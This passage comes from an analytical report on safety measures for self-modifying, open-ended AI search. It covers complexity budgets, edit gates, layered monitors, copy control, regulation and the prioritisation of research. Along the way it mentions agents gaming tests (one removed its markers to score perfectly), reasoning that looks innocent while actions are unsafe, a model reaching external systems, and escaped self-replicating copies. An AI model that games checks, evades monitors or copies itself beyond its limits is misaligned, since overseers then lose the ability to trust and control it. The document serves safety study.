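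Sheth and colleagues suggest keeping exploration within a fixed distance of behavior known to be safe, and using a language model to estimate the novelty and risk of candidates where no formal rule exists. The distance has to be measured from the original safe set, because if each variant only needs to be close to the last accepted one, 100 small steps can take the search 100 times as far as intended.

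*RRSI* (Xia, Han and colleagues, 2026) already uses a screen of this kind for a different purpose. A language model reads every proposed harness edit before testing and rejects any that contains task names, answers or other benchmark-specific content. This keeps a cheating variant from earning a high score that would lead later rounds to build on it. The same step could screen for removed permission checks or new network access, though the experiment does not show how well a language model would spot them.

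Ecoffet and colleagues also propose evolving agents in a crude simulator and testing them in a more realistic one, which would stand in for the real world at lower cost. With POET, researchers could change some of the physical constants or rebuild the obstacle course in a better physics engine.

For today's agents, the nearest equivalent to testing in a second environment is testing on benchmarks that the search never used, and capability often transfers badly. Xia and colleagues found that, on office work, four earlier methods kept little of their gains outside the tasks they had evolved on, and several ended up worse than the starting harness. Xu's evolved harness beat the seed by about 12.5 points on five new benchmarks, but most of that gain came from one of them. The permission experiments, which changed a service's rules after the editing, are closer to a transfer test for safety. A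 second environment can expose only the differences that its builder thought to include.

### A complexity budget, worked through

Sheth and colleagues propose complexity budgets, which limit how much one variant may differ from its parent, so that people can still follow what a system produces. Xu used one in the harness experiment.

The budget limits the lines of code that each rewrite may add, and it falls from 500 to 100 over five rounds. With rounds numbered from t = 0 to 4, the figures fit

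budget = 100 + 200 × (1 + cos(πt/4)).

The table adds the time a reviewer would need at an assumed reading speed of 100 lines an hour.

| Round | Lines the agent may add | Hours to review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 441 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 300 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 159 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 100 | 1.0 |

If a rewrite exceeds its budget, the controlling program keeps the old harness and has the agent try again. Xu added the rule after early runs in which the harness filled up with tricks for individual tasks and the agent was still making large edits in the last rounds. The budget constrained some models more than others. Two GLM models used 498 and 496 of the 500 lines in the first round, while the two GPT models stayed below their limits. The first GPT-5.6 Sol harness ended at 430 lines, which one person could read in an afternoon.

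Xia and colleagues limit the number of separate edits instead of the number of lines, and lower the limit over time. Having fewer edits in each candidate makes it easier to tell which one caused a change in the score, which would also help a safety auditor. Combined with their other restrictions, the limit produced gains of up to 4.3 points on benchmarks the search had never seen, and a harness that used 30% fewer tokens than one from unrestricted evolution. *DUET* (2026), a system in which a solver and a grader evolve together, lowers its limit from four edits to two and asks for a smaller revision when a candidate exceeds it. All of these developers were trying to control the search, not to make its products safe, but their results suggest that such limits can be imposed without reducing capability much.

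As a safety measure, Xu's version has two gaps. Deleted lines don't count toward the limit, so an agent could remove every permission check and stay within it. The limit also applies per round rather than per day, so a loop that ran ten rounds a day at the lowest limit could add 1,000 lines daily, which would take ten hours to read. A developer who wants people to read everything should base the limit on the available reviewing time. If a team can read 3,000 lines a week and the loop releases five variants a week, each variant can change at most 600 lines, including deletions.

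Even then, a one-line change can do great harm. Line counts also don't apply to changes in a model's weights, and there is no agreed measure of how much harder a change in weights makes the model to understand.

### A statistical gate for each change

Budgets limit the size of a change but not how often a useless or harmful one passes by chance. Suppose a developer tests 100 edits, none of which helps, and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly accepting the edit. About five edits will pass, and the chance that at least one does is 99.4%.

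*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) proposes setting one error budget for the whole run and allocating a smaller share of it to each successive edit. For example, the first edit could have a 2.5% chance of wrongful acceptance, the second 1.25%, and so on, so the total would never exceed 5% however long the run lasted. The method also lets the developer look at results during a test, and it rejects the edit when the evidence is unclear.

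The drawback is that later edits need stronger evidence. If each slice is half the previous one, the 20th edit would be allowed only about a one-in-20-million chance of wrongful acceptance. A gentler schedule, with slices proportional to 1/k² for the kth edit, would allow about one in 13,000. In a process meant to run forever, changes would therefore become harder and harder to make.

The guarantee also has a gap for self-modifying agents, because they propose new edits in response to earlier results and their edits change the conditions under which they are tested. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* treats this as an open problem and offers a cautious correction but no proof. The gate also protects only what the test measures, so it would have accepted the agent that got a perfect score by removing its markers.

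### Oversight by layers, people and evolving monitors

No team can inspect thousands of variants closely. Sheth and colleagues propose layered oversight, in which lightweight monitors check everything and pass doubtful cases to more resource-intensive reviewers. Suppose 1% of 10,000 variants are harmful, and the lightweight monitor catches 90% of those but also flags 2% of the harmless ones. Reviewers then examine 288 variants, and ten harmful ones get through. The 90% catch rate is far above the 9.1% needed to stop the harmful trait in the earlier example, but it may not be enough if the ten missed variants share something that hides them from the monitor.

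*Ouroboros* (2026) describes a coding agent that develops its own core code under several such layers. Reviewers check changes to the core, a version history makes them reversible, and fixed rules stop the agent's ordinary writing tools from changing the files that govern it. Its developers also treat the choice of language model as a change that needs an audit, because an agent that picks its own model could choose one that refuses less. In one incident, nearly all of the agent's unsaved work was deleted, and an existing rescue mechanism started before the operator reset the system. This rescue shows that the mechanism can work, but one case is too few to estimate how often it would.

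Fixed monitors become outdated as a system changes, so Sheth and colleagues suggest overseers that evolve along with it. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) reports an attempt to do this by evolving an agent's guardrail tools to meet new threats. The new tools systematically contained hidden vulnerabilities, even though the process had optimized them for safety. The developers concluded that evolution needs independent auditing, because reusing tools can spread a flaw. Similarly, adaptive tests in Eicher's simulation helped only when combined with better evaluators. A developer who evolves the overseer therefore has to audit both the overseer and the system it monitors as they change.

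Ecoffet and colleagues also propose letting people choose which variants reproduce, or training a model of human preferences to choose. Direct choice is slow, since one person spending five minutes on each of 5,000 variants would need about ten working weeks. OMNI later used a language model as a stand-in for human preferences when choosing tasks, but its developers did not test whether this made the agents safer. The main danger is that a preference signal can reward flattery, as user ratings did in the GPT-4o update.

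They also propose automatic interpretability, software that explains how a newly invented architecture works without a researcher analyzing it by hand. Work since 2020 has mostly addressed familiar architectures. In 2023, OpenAI researchers had GPT-4 write explanations for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. By GPT-4's own scoring, only a little over 1,000 of these explanations accounted for most of a neuron's strongest activity. An architecture produced by open-ended search would also not have had the years of study that language models have had.

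Most of today's loops avoid the problem by editing readable code. Sheth and colleagues suggest also having agents write out their reasoning, and Das and colleagues used a monitor that reads such reasoning to catch unsafe actions. A developer who also used the monitor's verdicts to select variants would risk selecting agents that write innocent-looking reasoning while still acting unsafely. Baker and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained a model against a monitor of its reasoning.

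### Correcting a system while it runs

Developers usually do most of a model's safety training before release. Sheth and colleagues argue that an open-ended system needs continual alignment, with new feedback about its goals and behavior as it reaches situations the earlier feedback did not cover. They note that existing methods for adjusting a model's reward assume a bounded task. In a self-training experiment by Shao and colleagues, a short round of safety training at the end recovered little of the lost safety, which is a discouraging precedent. Corrections during the run might work better, since each would have less to undo.

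*On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to start early. It proves that an agent that modifies itself keeps a standard guarantee of learning from examples only if there is a fixed limit on the capacity of the models it can turn itself into. Capacity is roughly how many different patterns a set of models can fit.

A textbook bound shows why this matters. Suppose k bits are enough to describe any rule the agent might adopt. To estimate every rule's error rate to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, it is enough to have

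200 × (k ln 2 + ln 40)

examples. That is about 14,600 examples for 100 bits and 139,000 for 1,000 bits. If the agent can make its rules longer without limit, no fixed number is enough. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies this to safety, arguing that human corrections are also a finite set of examples and may stop generalizing in an agent that expands without limit.

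The theorem covers the worst case, and modern neural networks routinely generalize well with far more capacity than such bounds would allow. A system that loses the guarantee may therefore still be able to learn from corrections. The proposed remedy is to cap capacity and accept an edit only if it beats the current version by a set margin on separate validation data. The cap resembles a complexity budget, except that it limits the total instead of each step. It would also rule out unlimited growth, which is much of the appeal of open-ended methods.

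### Testing the whole process

Sheth and colleagues want developers to evaluate the process as well as its latest product, which in practice means freezing copies at intervals and testing them all in the same way. Lin, Liu and colleagues did this for trading skills in *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026). Their benchmark has 1,800 sequences of tasks, each with five chances for an agent to update its memories or skills. After every update, they froze the agent and tested it on tasks it could not learn from.

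Most of the methods tested forgot less than an agent that kept no lessons. SkillOpt forgot more, and its losses were concentrated in a few sequences. Compared with that agent, it lost an average of 0.53 points on the benchmark's scale, but an average of 5.2 points in the worst tenth of cases. A developer who looked only at the overall average would have underestimated how badly an update could go.

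The agents also had trouble choosing among updates. Some of the updates they proposed brought large gains on unseen tasks, but the ones they kept consistently fell short of those gains. Lin and colleagues identify evaluating candidates as the main bottleneck. They measured trading performance, not safety, but a developer who selects for safety would also need a reliable way to tell good updates from bad ones.

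Comparing modified agents with unmodified twins is as important as regular checkpoints. Das and colleagues counted safety failures across all the test versions that their search generated. Modified agents failed in 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%), and their twins failed in 833 of 3,435 (24%). Without the twins, an evaluator might have blamed self-modification for all 1,105 failures. The search for hard tests inflated both rates.

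Researchers have studied repairs less than failures. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, which draws on 683 papers, finds little evidence on whether a repair reaches an agent's descendants or lasts once the agent starts changing again. Although an attacker needs only one way in, a repair has to remove the bad influence everywhere it might become active again. A developer could test whether a repair lasts by deleting an unsafe memory or skill, running the process for another 50 generations, and checking whether the behavior returns.

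### Control of copying and a test for evolvability

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry propose putting controls on replication, treating model variants as genetic material, and changing selection pressures so that deception gives no advantage, according to the abstract in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research describes central human control of copying as the proposal's most important recommendation. Laboratory loops already have a form of this control, because a controller does the copying. For models that anyone can download, it would mean restricting publication or policing many independent computers, and nobody has tried that at scale.

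The demand for complete control makes most sense for systems that can copy themselves outside a laboratory, since one escape could start a growing population. Even then, people could stop the spread without deleting every copy. Suppose each escaped copy would make two more on average. If defenders delete 60% of copies before they reproduce, each copy leaves an average of 0.8 successors, and one escape leads to about five copies in total before the line dies out. If defenders delete only 40%, each copy leaves 1.2 successors and the population can grow. Deletion would also favor the copies that are hardest to find, so defenders might not be able to keep deleting 60%.

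Rana and Singh want regulators to be able to tell when a deployed system needs such controls. Their evolvability risk assessment asks whether the model, together with its tools and surroundings, forms a working evolutionary loop. It has five criteria:

| Property | What a developer could record today | What is hard to see |
|---|---|---|
| The system starts new copies of itself | Every launch, and whether a person approved it | Copies on other people's computers |
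| Prompts, memories, tools or code persist | What each variant passes on | Traits that pass through training data |
| The system varies, for example by rewriting or merging | Edits, fine-tuning runs and merges | Small changes through everyday memory use |
| Something selects among variants | Written tests and release decisions | Pressure from engagement or evasion that nobody wrote down |
| The system can reach browsers, cloud services or robots | Permissions it has been granted | Access it gains by breaking in |

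A developer could therefore measure much of this today using ordinary logs from its own systems. But Rana and Singh offer no numbers or weights, and treating each criterion as a yes-or-no question would flag almost every system. An ordinary chatbot keeps features from one version to the next, varies, and competes for users, so it already meets three of the criteria in some form. Access to outside resources and copying without approval would be the main criteria separating dangerous systems from ordinary products.

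The Darwin Gödel Machine has inheritance, variation and selection, but its developers let only the controller make copies and limited outside access. Such systems could be rated by how many generations they can produce between human approvals, and by how many copies they can start on machines their developers do not control. The Darwin Gödel Machine's design would give it a score of zero on the second measure.

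Rana and Singh also list conditions for release: no autonomous acquisition of cloud computing, no unsupervised self-deployment, signed variants that developers can revoke, sandboxes, independent logs of risky tool calls, and shutdown tests set in advance. Developers could check most of these now. The shutdown tests are much harder, because they are meant to verify that a system stays corrigible (accepts correction and shutdown) in conditions unlike its training conditions. Like any test of behavior, they could also miss the rare failures that Müller and colleagues warn about.

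### Using open-ended search to find failures

Open-ended search can also help safety teams. Rainbow Teaming, a 2024 method that Sheth and colleagues cite, keeps an archive of prompts that make a language model misbehave. Each slot holds a prompt for one combination of harm and attack style. One model rewrites an existing prompt to fit a slot, another judges whether the new prompt works better than the one already there, and the archive keeps the better one. The separate slots prevent the search from collecting many versions of one successful attack.

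Rainbow Teaming searches for varied attacks on a language model and stores them in an archive sorted by category. It reports that more than 90% of the attacks succeeded on each model tested, and that training on them made a model considerably safer without making it less helpful. This is among the better evidence for any measure in this area, but the models stayed fixed during the search. A safety team would have to repeat the search as a self-modifying agent changed. The people who set up the archive choose its categories, so it is best at finding new examples of dangers they already had in mind.

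Sheth and colleagues accept that open-ended search can make AI more robust, but argue that it still needs safety analysis because the process that finds useful surprises can also produce failures outside the tested range. The hidden flaws in evolved guardrail tools support this argument. Safety teams can still use the method. They can easily check an evolved attack by running it, but an evolved defense may have a weakness that nobody has tried yet.

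### Whether existing frameworks and laws would cover a run

Most current rules are based on how capable a model is. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares early company policies and finds that developers planned to evaluate models before release, during training and afterwards. An open-ended loop that changes only an agent's code may fit none of these stages, because nobody is training the model and the agent may never be released.

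OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe risks, has a category for AI that speeds up AI research. In the 2025 version, a model was rated "High" if it helped every OpenAI researcher as much as a strong mid-career research engineer would. "Critical" meant fully automated research, or a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. A loop that improved quickly enough would eventually reach these levels, but a slow loop that produced deceptive agents would not. The company is now rewriting its rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). It also tightened its sandboxes and network permissions after an unreleased model reached external systems during internal tests.

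OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company intends to meet California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It covers models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, models in internal use that might get around oversight. It could therefore cover an internal run whose agents might escape control.

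It is less clear that the laws would cover changes to an agent's code. The EU act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and California's threshold is 10²⁶. Further training of a model's weights adds to this total, but rewriting its harness does not, even if the agent becomes much more capable. The underlying model would probably still be covered, but an outside group that evolved agents on top of it might have no duties under these provisions.

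Safety reports could also fall behind a fast open-ended loop. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, a secondary account, reports that OpenAI will consider at least every six months whether to update its safety reports on its most capable models. It must also revise a report if further training changes a model's abilities or a new integration raises the risk. A loop running ten rounds a day would complete about 1,800 generations between six-monthly checks, so any update in that time would depend on someone noticing that a generation met one of the conditions for revision.

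*Co-Lifecycle Governance for Learning Medical AI* describes how medical regulators' rules for products with fixed performance failed to fit AI that keeps changing after approval. The US Food and Drug Administration now lets a manufacturer submit a plan of future changes, with the tests each one must pass, and approves the plan along with the device. This works for a system that regularly retrains on new scans, but much less well for an open-ended system, because nobody can list its changes in advance. Regulators could still approve limits on an open-ended system's permissions and on who may copy it.

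A safety case could work in a similar way. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. In September 2026, OpenAI called for safety cases before training. For an open-ended run, a case that no variant can leave its sandbox, alter its own tests or copy itself is more likely to succeed than a case that every future variant will behave well, because engineers can test the sandbox and the controller by attacking them before the run begins. The broader case would fail for the same reasons that advance certification is difficult.

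In the same month, OpenAI's Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for mandatory national rules based on capability. Such rules would cover an open-ended run if regulators measured the whole agent again as it changed. If they measured only the model inside it, they would miss gains like those of the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose model never changed. Rana and Singh make the broader complaint that the EU act and the US government's voluntary risk framework focus on matters such as intended use, capability and human oversight, and do not address whether a system has become an evolving population.

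### The measures side by side

| Measure | Worry it addresses | Evidence so far | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fork a run and compare branches | Unpredictable outcomes | Repeated runs show similar average capability, with little comparison of safety | Many extra runs, at up to $22,000 each for a system like the Darwin Gödel Machine |
| Forbidden niches and limits on exploration | Danger during the search itself | A screen before testing works against benchmark cheating | A nearly perfect screen, and lost useful variants |
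| Transfer tests in a second environment | Failures after release | Capability gains often shrink, and permission rules can fail when a service changes | Building another realistic environment |
| Complexity budget | Lineages too large to audit | Several systems use one to control the search | Slower change, though it can save computation |
| Statistical gate for edits | Bad changes that pass by luck | A working method with an unproven correction | More testing for each later edit |
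| Layered oversight | Too many variants to review | Working safeguards in *Ouroboros*, with one reported rescue | False alarms, and misses by the first layer |
| Co-evolving oversight | Outdated monitors | Evolved guardrail tools had hidden flaws | Independent audits of the overseer |
| Automatic interpretability | Designs nobody understands | Partial results on familiar architectures | Substantial new research |
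| Human preferences in selection | Selection for unwanted traits | Useful for choosing tasks, but ratings also rewarded flattery | Reviewers' time, or errors in a model of their preferences |
| Alignment updates during the run | Drifting goals | Theory, and a weak repair after self-training | Repeated feedback and limits on growth |
| Testing the whole process | Outdated certificates | Checkpoints and twins reveal losses that a final test can hide | Tests of every checkpoint and its twin |
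| Central control of copying | Evolution outside human control | Normal in laboratory loops, untried across public models | Restrictions on publishing models |
| Evolvability assessment | A late response to an evolving population | A proposal without numerical thresholds | Detailed records for every variant |
| Automated search for attacks | Failures nobody thought to test | Strong results on fixed models | A new search as the system changes |

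## How much safety effort the problem warrants

Safety teams have limited staff, and a researcher who studies open-ended search has less time for other dangers. How much effort the subject deserves depends partly on how much of the work would be worth doing even if open-ended methods never became important. A developer risks little by doing that part first.

### Three kinds of work

General safety work lowers risk whatever route AI capability takes, while search-specific work lowers it only if open-ended search matters. Work on markets deals with selection by customers and competitors, which will continue whether or not any laboratory uses open-ended search to develop agents.

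| Kind of work | Examples |
|---|---|
| General | Secure sandboxes, scoring code that agents can't alter, tests for deception, monitors that read an agent's reasoning |
| Search-specific | Forking a run to compare outcomes, retesting an archive when the rules change, screening out forbidden variants before they run |
| Market | Equal audits for competing firms, liability for harm to third parties, rules on publishing model weights |

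Two of the remedies Hendrycks discusses target the market. One is regulation, and the other is an "AI Leviathan", a coalition of AI systems that would restrain selfish ones.

General safety work is hardest to separate from search-specific work when agents change after release. Rana and Singh point to Continual Harness, a system whose agent revises its own prompt, skills and memory during one uninterrupted run. Such an agent can become less safe without any archive or population, so developers will need to compare changed agents with unmodified copies even if open-ended search proves unproductive.

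Sheth and colleagues' list of ten safety levers gives a rough idea of how much safety work is specific to search. For each lever, they contrast what ordinary AI and open-ended AI require. Six of the open-ended requirements would apply to almost any agent that keeps learning: continuous oversight, alignment that is updated over time, benchmarks that change with the system, tracing how behavior evolves, stopping a bad trajectory early, and managing risk over long periods. The other four make sense mainly for a search: limits on exploration, test attacks on the whole process, an explicit choice between novelty and safety at the design stage, and adaptive computation budgets, which are mainly meant to avoid waste.

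Roughly a third of what people call open-ended safety is specific to open-ended search, and that third is a far smaller share of AI safety as a whole. This estimate involves judgment, but Sheth and colleagues say that several of the risks they describe also appear, in weaker form, in partly adaptive systems. The newer literature also supports it. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, cites papers on statistical tests for accepting an agent's edits and on keeping contaminated skills out of its library, and both methods would help with any agent that edits itself.

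### What search-specific work is worth

A simple formula gives the value of search-specific work:

V = p × Δ × r

p is the chance that open-ended methods become a main route to capability, Δ is the risk they would then add beyond market selection, and r is the share of that added risk the work removes. Risk means the chance of a catastrophe over a fixed period. The numbers in the examples below are illustrative.

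Suppose the risk is 10% without open-ended methods and 12% if they become a main route to AI capability. A project that removes a tenth of the extra 2 percentage points lowers the risk by 0.2 points if they do become a main route, and by nothing otherwise. If the chance of that is 50%, the project lowers the risk by 0.1 points on average. A developer choosing between this project and an equally expensive general project that lowers the risk by 0.1 points should therefore prefer the general one if the chance is below 50%.

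With a 10% chance, the search-specific project is worth only 0.02 point, but it is as good a use of money as the general project if it costs a fifth as much.

The formula multiplies its inputs, so doubling any one of them doubles the result. The input with the widest plausible range therefore matters most. The table changes one input at a time from a baseline of 0.05 point, calculated from a 25% chance, 2 points of extra risk and a 10% share removed.

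| Input | Low guess | High guess | Value at low guess | Value at high guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of becoming a main route | 5% | 75% | 0.01 point | 0.15 point |
| Extra risk | 0.1 point | 10 points | 0.0025 point | 0.25 point |
| Share of the extra risk removed | 2% | 30% | 0.01 point | 0.15 point |

The answer depends most on the extra risk, which can change it by a factor of 100. The chance cannot exceed 100%, so raising it from 25% to certainty only multiplies the value by four. Estimates of the extra risk are not close to any such limit, and experts disagree about it more than about anything else in the formula. It could be negative if laboratories with good tests bred safer systems than the market would otherwise get. At 5 points of extra risk, the search-specific project is at least as valuable as the general one if the chance is 20% or more. Below 1 point, it is less valuable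 whatever the chance.

The chance is uncertain too. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes promising results from self-improving systems in coding and other fields, but says it is unclear how well self-improvement loops can make frontier AI research more efficient. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, argues that researchers lack even clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes when AI systems design better ones. Evidence about recursive self-improvement also applies only indirectly to open-ended search, since an AI could help design its successor through ordinary engineering.

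The formula can mislead if the inputs depend on each other. Suppose there is an even chance that the extra risk is 4 points or zero, and that the work removes 5% of it in the dangerous case and would have removed 15% in the harmless one. The averages are still 2 points and 10%, and multiplying them gives a value of 0.2 points if the route becomes important. The true value is 0.5 × 4 × 5% = 0.1 points, or half as much. The formula therefore overstates the value of safety methods that work best on systems that were never going to be dangerous.

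A developer can also try to lower the chance that open-ended methods become a main route to AI capability. *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025) argues that autonomous self-improving AI is neither the fastest nor the safest way to superintelligence, and that researchers should build AI that collaborates with them on research. If the extra risk is 2 points, lowering the chance by five percentage points is worth 0.1 point, as much as the general project. However, a single company that gives up the method may barely lower the chance if its competitors continue. Conitzer's paper includes a game-theoretic analysis of this kind of choice, in which two parties each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement.

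### Whether general safety work already covers it

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher now at Google DeepMind, gives the clearest statement of the view that open-ended search needs little separate safety work. In *AI safety research problems in the AI-GA framework* (2020), he reviewed that year's proposals by Ecoffet and colleagues and called the problems reasonable to work on. But he expected the work to look very similar to safety work on agents trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent for good results. He saw "differences in difficulty, not differences in what problems qualitatively need to be solved".

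Shah was most enthusiastic about Ecoffet and colleagues' proposal to study how particular environments make the outcome of a search easier to control. Shah noted that people who train agents by reinforcement learning would also want to know this, for example what kind of environment leads agents to become cautious about risk.

Sheth and colleagues disagree, arguing that ordinary safety methods assume a fixed objective, a bounded task and a model that changes little after testing, and that an open-ended system has none of these. A summary of their paper, ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *What If AI Never Stops Learning?* (2026), makes the milder claim that existing techniques "may not be sufficient".

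The contrast is smaller in practice than in theory, because today's agents already pursue long tasks, save what they learn and change their own tools. Their developers will have to stop assuming a static model anyway, and general safety work will then remove part of the extra risk that search-specific work was meant to remove. If it removes half of the 2 points of extra risk, the search-specific project needs a 100% chance of success to match the general one.

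The permission experiments are a good test of Shah's view, and they mostly support it. The main fix for the persistent failures was retesting the archived programs, which is a very ordinary safety method. But a team that studied only single agents would not have looked at the scores in an archive. The search-specific work here was finding out where to apply a familiar method, which is useful but takes much less effort than inventing a new one.

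A difference in difficulty can still matter a great deal when the problem is the same in kind. A monitor that misses one in ten harmful variants may be good enough when there are ten of them but not when there are 10,000. Shah's argument gives more reason to expect the same research fields to be useful than to expect their current methods to be enough.

### Precaution and its costs

Sheth and colleagues make their demand in stronger and weaker forms. In the introduction, they write that the risks must be addressed "before further development". In the title, they ask only that safety come before deployment, and in the abstract they refer to large-scale deployment. In reply to critics who fear that caution could slow valuable research, they say they don't want to constrain open-ended development broadly, and that early analysis would help prevent regulators from overreacting later.

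Halting development of open-ended methods until researchers understand the risks would give up whatever the methods could contribute in the meantime, including to safety. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) cites Rainbow Teaming, an automated search for attacks, as a case in which open-ended methods produced training data that made models safer. Testing before deployment would give up much less, and it fits the recommendations of Sheth and colleagues better than a halt does. They ask funders to set aside resources for safety research on open-ended AI, policy makers to require audits of sufficiently capable systems, and companies to test their guardrails and assess catastrophic risks with outsiders.

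Müller and colleagues rely on the precautionary principle. They quote the version in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible damage. They go further than the declaration, arguing that when the possible outcomes include the collapse of society, the only acceptable course is to act on the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. They call for immediate regulation.

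The two rules lead to different conclusions. The Rio wording fits the formula, because somebody has to estimate costs and benefits to know whether a measure is cost-effective. The worst-case rule replaces that estimate with the most pessimistic one. Suppose 99 experts put the extra risk at half a point and one puts it at 20 points. The average is about 0.7 point, so with a 25% chance and a 10% share removed, the work is worth about 0.017 point. Under the worst-case rule, the one expert's estimate makes it worth 0.5 point, nearly 30 times as much.

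The worst-case rule also can't rank dangers. Experts can describe how engineered pandemics, nuclear war or ordinary AI development could each lead to collapse, so the rule would give all three an equal claim to funding. It is more useful for deciding whether to take a danger seriously than for deciding how many people should work on it.

Boudry objects that the precautionary principle counts the harm a new technology might do and overlooks the benefits people lose without it. He gives three examples:

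- Opposition to nuclear power led to more burning of fossil fuels, and air pollution from those fuels killed tens of thousands of people.
- Opposition to Golden Rice, a crop engineered to supply vitamin A, left many children with stunted growth or blindness that it could have prevented.
- Several countries suspended the AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine over blood clots, although the disease caused far more clots than the vaccine did.

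These cases show that precaution can kill people, but they are not a fair sample, since Boudry chose ones in which the feared harm turned out to be small. He says that the dangers of AI may not be exaggerated to the same degree. He also notes that Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar and longtime critic of the precautionary principle, accepts a narrower "anti-catastrophe principle" for risks that are truly terrible and irreversible. Boudry writes that if the experts who warn of catastrophe are right, no promised benefit would justify the risk.

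The dispute is then about whose estimates to use. Müller and colleagues cite the fact that their intuitions agree with those of Hendrycks. Boudry replies that knowledge of machine learning is not enough, because predictions about power-seeking AI also depend on what it takes for a system to have goals, which psychologists and biologists study. Applying that standard would shift the range of expert opinion, and therefore the worst case. His reply is less effective against Müller and Szathmáry, who are biologists.

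Müller and colleagues also disagree with Boudry about how well anyone can foresee the danger. They say that before COVID-19, scientists knew every conceivable route by which a new animal disease could reach people, and that stricter rules could have limited those routes. Boudry answers that many epidemiologists had considered influenza the most likely source of a pandemic, and that nobody could have listed the mutations that made the new coronavirus so disruptive. He expects feral AI to be just as hard to predict.

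If Boudry is right about prediction, that is an argument for broad rules that don't depend on guessing the particular threat. One such rule is a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, which both Boudry and his opponents support. An ordinary weighing of benefits and harms also favors the ban, so people can support it without accepting the worst-case rule. Few useful products need to copy themselves onto computers without authorization, so the ban gives up little, while a single release could be impossible to undo.

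Complete central control over copying would be much more burdensome, and it remains disputed because many researchers and companies depend on models that anyone can download. Precaution alone can't justify it without an estimate of the extra risk.

### Who works on it now

No funding call or company team seems to be devoted to the safety of open-ended search. Existing work is funded through broader programs. Sheth and colleagues had support from a European Union network on secure and safe AI and from the German research ministry. Four of the five work at CISPA, a German center for information security, and the fifth works at the ELLIS Institute Tübingen.

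Some funders pay for research that helps estimate how likely open-ended methods are to become a main route to AI capability. Two philanthropic organizations, Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences, funded *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), which reports two case studies of AI agents doing research. OpenAI provided free use of one of its models. Studies like this help estimate the chance in the formula, but they don't measure the extra risk.

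Work comparing the risks of different routes is also rare. *Paradigms of Artificial General Intelligence and Their Associated Risks* describes one such project at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The project's leaders, José Hernández-Orallo and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, also took part in a study of whether safety researchers cover the right kinds of AI.

General safety work has far more people than safety work on open-ended methods. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, Shah called company safety teams "probably the biggest force" in what happens technically to make AI systems safe. He said that building safety features into Google's Gemini models means dealing with hundreds of interacting constraints, which increases the demand for software engineers relative to machine-learning researchers. The formula leaves out this difference in skills. A researcher who is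 good at designing experiments on evolving agents may not be who a company needs for general safety work, in which case moving that researcher would take less away from that work than you would expect from headcount alone.

Developers of open-ended systems do some safety work themselves, but it consists mostly of precautions such as the sandboxes and time limits around the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents. Interest in capabilities has grown faster. Sheth and colleagues list workshops on open-ended learning at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2023 and 2024, and a keynote at another leading conference in 2025.

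This neglect raises the value of the next project, because the first researchers in a field usually find the easiest results. Suppose the first team removes 10% of the extra risk and a second team of the same size removes another 5%. To justify the second team's cost, the chance that open-ended methods become a main route to AI capability must be twice as high as for the first. The current shortage is therefore a good argument for a few more teams, but not for a large program.

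### Starting while systems are weak

*AI Paradigms and AI Safety* (Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2020) examined whether safety researchers anticipate future AI systems. It sorted AI into 14 kinds of technique and 10 kinds of product and tracked how much attention each received. According to Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter, safety research lagged behind new paradigms by about five years and tended to neglect the less dominant ones.

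Shah did not think this was clearly a mistake. He wrote that if the dominant paradigm has half of all research, it may have 80% of later deployments, and could then deserve 80% of safety research. Predicting the next dominant paradigm is very difficult, so it may be more efficient to wait until one wins and then move resources, even if the move takes five years.

Whether a five-year lag is acceptable depends on how fast the new route develops. If it takes eight years to go from first good results to wide use, safety researchers who start five years late still have three years to prepare. If it takes two years, the systems are in wide use for three years before safety work starts. Safety work on open-ended search has sometimes come sooner. Ecoffet and colleagues published their proposals in 2020, a year after Clune's paper, and Shao and colleagues measured safety losses in self-modifying agents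 in the same year that the Darwin Gödel Machine appeared. But most of the 2020 proposals could not be tried for about five years, because suitable systems did not exist.

The main argument for early work is that experiments are cheaper and safer now. Current agents mostly edit readable code, their language models stay fixed, and a failed experiment in a sandbox is unlikely to harm anyone. Researchers can run many small searches and see what goes wrong. Once agents change their own weights or can recognize a test, the same experiments will be harder to interpret and riskier to run. Lineage records and tamper-proof scoring are also easier to build in before companies depend on systems that lack them.

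Results from weak systems may not carry over to strong ones, and some work can't start early because nobody can learn to interpret an architecture that a search hasn't yet produced. Shah's suggestion to wait makes most sense in these cases. It makes less sense for cheap experiments on how archives preserve faults or whether repairs reach an agent's descendants, because today's systems already have the mechanisms involved.

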